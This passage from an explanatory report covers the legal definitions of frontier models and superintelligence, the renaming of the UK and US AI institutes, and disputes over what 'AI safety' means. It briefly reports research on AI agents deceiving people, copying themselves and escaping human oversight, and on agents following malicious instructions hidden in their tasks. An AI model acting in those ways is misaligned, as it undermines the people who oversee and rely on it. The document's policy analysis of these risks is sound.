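6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

| Name and measure | Main test | Does it cover the model? |
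|---|---|---|
| "Dual-use foundation model", Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | For reporting duties, more than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| "Covered model", SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10²⁶ operations, or expected performance matching a 2024 model above that line | Only if it performs unusually well for its compute |
| "Covered model", SB 1047, final version (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs | No |
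| "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk", EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| "Frontier model", California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| "Frontier model", New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| "Frontier model", the federal FRONTIER Act (a 2026 bill) | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |

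The EU's threshold is one-tenth of the American one. A developer whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering its benchmark results, number of users and other criteria. Under current American laws, training compute alone determines whether the label applies to a foundation model.

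Executive Order 14110 had two definitions of "dual-use foundation model". The broad one covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert design a biological weapon, or could easily be modified to do them well. Under the narrow one, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote detailed criteria, companies only had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The 400-billion-parameter model might have met the broad definition, but its developer would not have had to report on it.

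The model could still become a frontier model in California or New York. Both states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 7 × 10²⁵ operations of either would bring the total to 1.06 × 10²⁶. They don't count the computing a model does when it answers users' questions. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing at that stage, as Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

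### From "or" to "and"

The two versions of SB 1047 used the same name and the same 10²⁶ compute threshold, but they would have covered different models as the technology advanced. The May 2024 version would have covered any model trained above the threshold, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained above the threshold in 2024. This second test would have kept the law up to date as developers learned to get better performance from less compute.

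After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly amended it several times. The final version dropped the performance test and covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It had a separate test for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. The table shows how each version would have treated three hypothetical future models if the compute threshold had stayed the same.

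| Future model | May 2024 version ("or") | Final version ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, performs like a 10²⁶ model from 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations, costs $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations, costs $200 million | Covered | Covered |

In 2024 the cost test made no difference, because training a model with 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million. It would have mattered once computing became cheaper. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold. The agency could therefore have lowered the compute threshold to cover an efficient but dangerous model, and the law still would not have applied if the model cost too little to train.

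According to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the original definition in New York's RAISE Act required more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test and the part on distillation, so the definition now matches California's.

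The amendments also changed which companies have the most duties, while keeping the term "frontier models". The original act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The new version uses California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A start-up that has spent $300 million on computing but earns $40 million a year would have been a "large developer" under the old text but isn't a "large frontier developer" under the new one. It still has to publish basic information and report incidents, but the civil penalties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply only to large frontier developers. For those companies, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

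The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count a developer as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would be large under the federal bill but not in California. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $300 million in AI spending would be large only in California.

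Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A threshold can become too low and too high at once

When the Biden administration set the threshold at 10²⁶ in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A category meant for a handful of models would then include many that are no longer exceptional.

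Better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. Distillation can reproduce much of a large model's behavior with a fraction of the compute. A model below the compute threshold may therefore be as capable as one above it. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models but also more of the efficient ones that could be dangerous, and lowering it would cover more of both.

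The United States repeatedly raised the speed threshold in its export controls on high-performance computers, but the measure of speed itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years.

Legislators have provided for changes to these thresholds in different ways. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself and add benchmarks to it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would also have to set them to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. If efficient models became dangerous at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the official would need to lower the threshold to cover them but would have no power to do so.

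### What a narrow category leaves out

Laws on frontier models don't cover simple software for screening tenants or recognizing faces, and they do little about discrimination by the largest models. If a frontier model unfairly rejected a million job applicants, this would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because nobody would die or be seriously injured and no property would be lost.

The exclusion doesn't follow from the threshold, though, because a legislature can choose which harms a law covers separately from which models it covers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, also uses 10²⁶, but it calls the systems above that line "advanced artificial intelligence systems". It would have the government test them for several kinds of harm, including "a significant erosion of civil liberties".

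Consumer groups want legislators to use more specific terms than "AI". *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (2025), by Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, argues that people use "AI" for products with different uses and harms, from chatbots to license plate readers, rent-setting software and spam filters. Grouping these products makes each bill look like a vote on technological progress, and lets opponents claim that a rule for one product might prevent a cure for cancer. The paper recommends that a law name a particular technology, setting or harm. For example, a law could ban chatbots from conducting therapy, or require bias testing of automated decision systems before anyone sells or uses them. Williams and Winters prefer to call the whole group "automated systems" because they consider "AI" a marketing term.

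Their advice on drafting is sound, but they don't identify a bill that failed because it used the word "AI". They mention House Republicans' proposal to stop states from regulating AI. It relied on the arguments they criticize, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

That proposal also shows that a broad term can reduce protection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have restricted state laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. Those laws could have included rules on hiring software and rent-setting algorithms. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked only state laws about developing AI models, and only for three years. It would have threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act but spared most laws about how people use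 AI. A campaigner might therefore want a broad term in a law that imposes duties on companies and a narrow one in a law that limits what states can do.

Maldonado wants to keep the frontier category small for a different reason. If it grows, developers of fairly harmless models will have to pay for audits and risk plans, and regulators will find it harder to focus on the exceptional cases. She would leave discrimination and surveillance to laws about how people use AI, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act. She also wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

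Maldonado and the consumer groups agree that different harms need different laws. Separate laws work well only where legislators have passed both kinds. A well-drafted frontier law does not protect a tenant in a state with no law on automated decisions. Maldonado's definition would also bring back the problem that led legislators to use compute, because a developer might not know whether the law covers a model until the model is trained.

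### Bills that define "superintelligence"

People usually understand "superintelligence" to mean something far more capable than humans. Two bills in Congress define the term by what a system can do, but neither requires the system to be that capable.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that could easily be modified to meet these conditions also counts. But companies' duties depend on how much computation they use to train a system, not on whether it meets this definition. Developers of systems that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to join a federal testing program, and could not release those systems unless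 they did. The program would study whether superintelligence was approaching and draw up options for the government, including nationalization.

In a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, the definition would decide whether someone had committed a crime. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, propose a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. A system would count if it met either of two tests:

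- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It has sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The first test might cover models that people already use. OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, the day Sanders first announced his plan for a ban. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A prosecutor could argue that such a model matches people across a broad range of tasks. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would not include it unless it also met their conditions on autonomy and self-modification. As with SB 1047, joining the tests with "or" makes a definition much broader than joining them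 with "and".

The verb in a legal definition also affects which systems it covers. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the Associated Press report on the bill, describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" and omits the word "match". That wording is closer to the everyday meaning of superintelligence and might not cover current models. Someone who would ban superintelligence might not want to ban the assistant on their phone, so a poll that used only the name could overstate support for the broader definition that includes "match". Cappelletti writes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

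### Did the name matter once the number was set?

The name seems to have had little effect on which models the compute laws cover. SB 1047 regulated "covered models", a term that means nothing outside the bill, but it used the same threshold as the laws on "frontier models". The threshold came from the 2023 executive order. The largest models at the time had taken no more than about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold was a way to reach the next generation. It then spread as legislators copied one another's text. New York's definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk match California's almost word for word, and Illinois and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold. The federal sponsors say they want to prevent a patchwork of state rules, which gives them a reason to keep the text similar.

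The word "frontier" could matter more when officials update the definitions. SB 53 calls for recommendations that would keep "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", meaning the cutting edge. If the best models of 2030 take 10²⁸ operations to train, officials could reasonably recommend a threshold that excludes models trained with 10²⁷, even if those are as dangerous as ever. The FRONTIER Act starts with the same name and number but ties its updates to catastrophic risk, so it should keep covering those models if they still pose that risk.

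Even here, California's legislators may have chosen the word "frontier" to fit a policy they already wanted. They wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and they could have written the same rule using the phrase "the most advanced models". They also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

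*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a test that would fit the meaning of "frontier" better than a compute threshold does. A law could treat a model as "frontier" until regulators understood its abilities and risks, much as US chemical law treats a substance as "new" until it is on an official list. Under the four "frontier" laws and bills that use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a model above the threshold remains a frontier model however well people understand it.

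A name can also limit a regulator if the legislature doesn't define it precisely. In 2010 the US Department of Energy decided that "small electric motors", a term in an energy law, included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not "small". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the department won in 2011 because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024. If Congress passed a law on "frontier models" without setting a numerical threshold or clearly authorizing an agency to set one, a company could argue that its three-year-old model was no longer at the frontier, and a judge would decide what the word meant.

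## What changed when governments took "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes?

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers took bias and freedom of speech off its agenda. Its researchers kept studying whether people can stay in control of advanced AI. The American institute changed more when a new administration dropped "safety" from its name four months later, but the administration had already begun removing the word from official documents.

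Neither institute is a regulator, and politicians can change what it does by announcement. Unlike the definition of "frontier model" in California's law, an institute's name doesn't decide which companies have duties. A new name therefore matters only if it influences the politicians, the staff or the companies whose models the institute tests.

### One British institute, four names

In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* describes a body that would build "sovereign" British capability and help public services adopt the technology. The plan included safety, mainly to win the trust of the public and businesses. The announcement did not mention testing models for dangerous abilities.

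The taskforce's work changed before its name did. Sunak appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it in June, and over the summer Hogarth hired researchers to evaluate the risks of advanced models. His first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), announced the second name on September 7 and gave "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason. Ministers also described the role as one the taskforce already had, telling Parliament that the new name was "explicitly acknowledging" its role in evaluating such risks, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

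The third name came with a real reorganization. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on October 26, as Donelan told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). It opened on November 2, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the institute's remit in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute kept the taskforce's testing and research, while the department took back the jobs of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability, which left little of the original plan from April. The institute was to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

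Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the fourth name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name would reflect the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office.

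| Name | Money announced | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023) | £100 million to start | One frontier AI researcher in the whole department in June |
| Frontier AI Taskforce (September 2023) | No new sum | Researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience, rising to 150 by late October |
| AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | The taskforce's 2024–25 funding, repeated every year to the end of the decade if still needed | 23 researchers by February 2024 |
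| AI Security Institute (February 2025) | No new sum | More than 100 experts by October 2026 |

The count of 23 comes from *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), and the count of more than 100 from *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by the AI minister. The two counts may cover different kinds of staff, but the institute clearly did not shrink. Hogarth had planned to reach 50 or 60 by the end of 2024, so much of the growth was under way before the government removed "safety" from the name.

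Recent spending on the institute is harder to trace. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports another £500 million in the latest Budget, but that sum also pays for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The document gives no separate figure for the institute.

### What the minister excluded

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, to explain the new name. The institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech," he wrote. He said other work in his department dealt with those matters, including its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds work on bias and discrimination.

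In a statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The founding paper contradicts him on bias. It listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the subjects of the institute's early evaluations, and suggested that researchers might develop ways to check training data for bias.

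But Kyle's description better fits what the institute had been doing. Hogarth's February 2024 report described research on how AI affects individuals and society without mentioning bias. *Our fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, announced the institute's first test results, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. Bias had apparently become a low priority at least nine months before the renaming. Kyle made this practice a policy, which was harder for the staff to reverse.

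His assurance that the rest of his department would deal with bias also lasted only until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, but did not mention the programs on bias. Even if those programs continue elsewhere, they were not set up to test unreleased models, which the institute does.

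Kyle used "security" to mean national security, but the institute's founding paper had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, for example by hackers who want to steal a model. Under that definition, a chatbot that helps someone make a chemical weapon is a safety problem, because nobody has attacked the chatbot. If the institute had followed its published definition, it would have had to give up most of the work Kyle wanted it to do, so the word "security" did not determine the new remit by itself.

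### The work before and after

The clearest way to judge the effect of the British renaming is to check whether the institute still covers the four areas of testing that Hogarth listed in February 2024.

| Area in February 2024 | Examples after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Misuse, especially for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons | Cyber tests of open and closed models; the criminal misuse team |
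| Effects on individuals and society | Large experiments on how chatbots persuade people; bias excluded |
| Autonomous systems, including their ability to copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful AI | Tests of how well people can monitor AI agents; a warning to the prime minister about AI that builds AI |
| Safeguards | Grants for research on preventing misuse |

In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's website featured both the cyber tests and the persuasion research. Persuasion has more to do with what people believe than with weapons or hacking, yet the institute kept it as a topic after the renaming. It dropped bias, although the founding paper had put both under "societal impacts".

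Research on losing control of AI also continued. The institute's first grant fund under its new name offered researchers up to £200,000 for work that included ensuring "oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. By 2026 the institute was examining models' behavior before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment as unsolved and reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening.

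On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors raised the same concern with the prime minister in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026). The founding paper had called this kind of risk "loss of control", and the institute was now warning about it more forcefully than in 2023.

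This comparison shows that the work continued under the new name, but not that the name had no effect. Published research shows which subjects the institute studied, but not how many people it assigned to each. The models also changed, and AI companies now use AI to build their next ones, which would have led any testing body to study control more. The institute might have done more of this research, or the same amount, if it had kept "safety" in its name.

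The official mission has also changed. On its *About us* page, the AI Safety Institute described its mission as minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The AI Security Institute now aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and to develop and test ways to reduce them. Neither statement uses the word "safety" or "security", and the newer one could cover nearly any serious risk.

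### The American institute

The US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, far less than Britain's initial £100 million. In February 2024, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations joined its work. In late 2024, the American and British institutes together tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development.

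Before Donald Trump returned to office, some members of Congress already wanted a name without "safety". In 2024, Axios reported, a committee approved a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The bill did not become law.

Under Trump, officials changed the agreement for consortium members before they changed the institute's name. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the new agreement had dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and had added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left the month before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on June 3, complaining that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". NIST did not rename the consortium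 until May 2026.

Under the plan Lutnick announced, the center would keep much of the institute's testing. It would make voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluate "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments. Lobbying against foreign regulation is an odd task for a testing body, and the words "standards" and "innovation" in the center's new name don't require it.

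The word "demonstrable" may matter more than anything in the center's name. Researchers can show that a model helps with a cyberattack by giving it a network to break into, but they can't easily demonstrate in advance that a future model will escape human control. An official could use the word to reject work on that danger, though the administration did not go that far. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 included the center in a research program on understanding how AI systems work internally and controlling their behavior. Many researchers would call this AI safety, although the plan avoided the term.

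In its best-known early evaluation, published in the fall of 2025, the center compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. It also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The center was thus testing the political content of chatbots in the same year that the British institute gave up questions of bias and freedom of speech. Both had lost the word "safety" from their names, so the loss can't explain this difference, which came from their governments' different aims.

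The center may since have been renamed again. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) referred to a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same body. If so, officials who considered "safety" too alarming or too restrictive have adopted "super intelligence", a term that many people find more alarming.

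### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The word "safety" also disappeared from the names of the international AI summits. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The May 2024 summit in South Korea was officially the AI Seoul Summit, although the British institute's progress report called it the "Seoul AI Safety Summit". France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

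Each host country chose its summit's name and agenda. Britain concentrated on the most severe risks, while France gave more attention to investment and AI in the public interest, and India to development and access. The names fit those agendas, but there is no sign that they caused them. The Seoul summit dropped "safety" from its name eight months before Trump took office, so his administration was not the first to drop the word from international meetings.

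The Trump administration changed the mood. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the summit's declaration, which Britain said did not adequately address national security. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name three days after Vance's speech. The decision was probably made before the speech, since three days is very little time to plan a new name, a new team and a ministerial speech, but Kyle could have foreseen what Vance would think.

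The word "safety" returned in November 2026, when six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The drafters avoided choosing between "safety" and "security" by putting both in the title, but the title added no obligations.

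Later that month Burnham promised to put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants an agreement, the Manchester Compact, centred on human control of AI. By then he had the directors' letter and evidence that AI had helped attackers disrupt a government department. Such events seem to explain the return of "safety" better than a change in fashion does.

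### Did the new name narrow the work or protect it?

On the day Britain renamed its institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The American advocacy group argued that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as a terrorist or a fraudster. It compared this to worrying only about who is flying an airplane and ignoring whether the airplane is safe. An AI system that failed while running a power grid could do great damage without anyone intending it.

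That was a reasonable reading of the announcement, since every example in it involved a criminal or an enemy. But Kyle also warned in his letter to Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves", and the institute has continued to research those risks. The Center for AI Policy was right that the remit had narrowed, but the institute dropped bias, which the Center treated as debatable, and kept working on the failures the Center feared most.

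The new name may instead have protected the institute's work. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that the title might change but insisted that "the work needs to go on." The British institute depends on American companies for early access to their models, and it had tested some of those models with its American partner. If officials in Washington associated "safety" with censorship, the word "security" gave them less reason to object.

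Governments may plausibly have changed the names to protect the institutes, but the evidence is circumstantial. Kyle never gave this as a reason, though he would have been unlikely to say so publicly if it was. His government was not hostile to the work. In Munich he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also argued that Britain could not enjoy AI's benefits unless it reduced the risks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The explanation fits better in the United States, where the institute survived under a president who had revoked the executive order on AI behind much of its early work. Even there, the administration might have kept a body that tests Chinese models whatever its name.

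The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) offers a third interpretation of the British renaming, that it signals a broader mandate covering both safety and security. This is the least convincing interpretation, because the institute's founding paper already included both. Still, well-informed observers have taken the same one-word change to mean a narrower mandate, a wider one and no change, which suggests that the word reveals little about the institute's work.

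The Center for AI Policy points out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so a literal translation of the institute's name would be the same before and after February 2025. A Chinese minister who wanted to exclude bias from such an institute's work could not rely on this change of name and would have to list what the institute should stop doing, as Kyle did in his letter.

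## Who decides what "AI safety" and "alignment" mean?

Nobody has the authority to decide what "AI safety" and "alignment" mean, so researchers, companies, funders and governments each use definitions that suit their own work. "Safety" has come to include more kinds of harm, while AI companies have narrowed "alignment" to qualities they can train and measure. These changes can affect who gets research money and which experts lawmakers consult. They have had less effect on the law itself, because legislators have mostly named particular dangers instead of using either term.

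### Three definitions of "AI safety"

Suppose a foundation has money for "AI safety" and receives three proposals. One team wants to test whether advanced models resist shutdown, another wants to detect failing sensors in driverless cars, and a third wants to look for racial bias in tenant-screening software. The foundation's definition of "AI safety" determines which proposals qualify. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three definitions.

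| Definition of AI safety | Which proposals qualify | What a law on "AI safety" would cover | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing any harm from AI | All three | Nearly every harmful use | Questions that aren't about harm, such as who should hold power over AI |
| Preventing catastrophe from advanced AI | Shutdown | A few of the most capable models | Bias, privacy and most accidents |
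| A branch of safety engineering | Sensors, and the others if they use engineering methods | Systems whose hazards engineers can identify and test | Theoretical work, such as whether intelligent agents tend to seek power |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broadest definition. They find that many researchers describe the field this broadly but follow a narrower definition in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, mentioned "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" but added that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

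They think a good definition should explain why the field's usual topics belong together, and that using it should help reduce harm. They have a good case on the first point. Much of what people call AI safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the results apply to small harms as well as catastrophes. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both.

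Their case on the second point assumes that funders can tell which projects will prevent the most harm. If they can, a field open to all projects would do at least as well as fields limited to catastrophe or to engineering, because it could choose any project that those fields could. But funders can't reliably compare bias in housing with a small chance of human extinction. With a broad definition, they might fund whatever is easiest to measure. A field reserved for catastrophes would protect research that loses out in such comparisons.

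In response to a similar worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it, and they suspect that it doesn't. Part of the dispute is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is and how much research can do to prevent it, which no definition can settle.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that, under the catastrophe definition, two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that tied its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. They want funders to stop requiring researchers to make that link, and AI companies to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams. Funders and companies could make these changes without agreeing on a definition.

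### Has "safety" stretched?

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" has grown, rather than defending a definition. It uses an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that words for harm tend to broaden over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. People later applied the word to milder acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and to new settings such as offices and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

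Fearnley and Habli start from the meaning of "safety" in safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards for electronics and cars use a similar meaning. Fearnley and Habli argue that in discussions of AI, the word has crept horizontally to cover other kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk. They argue that it has also crept vertically to cover less severe harm, from physical injury and severe psychological damage down to effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, such as dependence on a chatbot.

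According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, people have defined "AI safety" as preventing catastrophe for as long as the phrase has existed. So the first people to write about "AI safety" already had existential risk in mind, even though engineers had not meant that by "safety". The two groups may have used the word "safety" for different things from the beginning. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this, noting that their comparison also covers the move from safety in general to AI safety in particular.

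Their legal evidence for vertical creep is also weaker than it looks. They quote the EU AI Act as banning certain manipulative systems that cause "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the 2021 proposal. The final Act requires "significant harm", so it is not evidence that lawmakers lowered the threshold to mild distress.

Fearnley and Habli see both benefits and costs in the broader meaning. One benefit is to safety cases, the structured arguments developers in industries such as nuclear power use to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose. If "safe" can refer to many kinds of harm, developers have to state which ones they considered and why they accepted the remaining risk.

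The main drawback of defining "safety" so broadly is that the term gives little guidance. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the Bletchley Park summit declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers.

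Albergotti's comparison is a good argument against giving one regulator responsibility for every harm from AI, but not against studying those harms together. One university department can research both tenant screening and biological weapons even if different agencies enforce the rules on each. The broad definition causes more trouble when an institution with limited staff adopts it, as Britain's institute did before a minister removed bias from its agenda.

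### The dispute with "AI ethics"

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and working conditions call their field "AI ethics". Some of them want the word "safety" to cover their concerns too. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that making advanced AI safe also means protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Others don't want their work associated with the word. The linguist Emily Bender objected to talk of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety researchers because it implied that they had once been a single field.

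The dispute is partly about influence. A government holding a summit on "AI safety" is likely to invite people known for AI safety, which under the catastrophe definition excludes most researchers who study bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want lawmakers to hear from both groups.

Some critics go further and argue that existential risk gets more attention than it deserves. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers defined dangerous AI by whether it was conscious, which nobody knows how to test, and few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues want to shift attention from the worst imaginable outcome to how companies and governments use AI now.

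Their criticism of those papers may be fair, but their sample is a poor guide to the best arguments because it includes only work indexed in two academic databases. They acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their political evidence is also mixed. They write that Vice President JD Vance's ties to technology investors helped to move existential risk to the center of US policymaking, but Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

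Grouping all of this research under the name "AI safety" would not address all of ethics researchers' concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that their definition leaves out work on power and legitimacy, and that work on accountability aims mainly at justice for people AI has already harmed. Whether the police should have facial recognition at all, even if it never makes a mistake, is more than a safety question. A funder that replaced its ethics program with a safety program could therefore drop some research by accident.

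### Safetywashing

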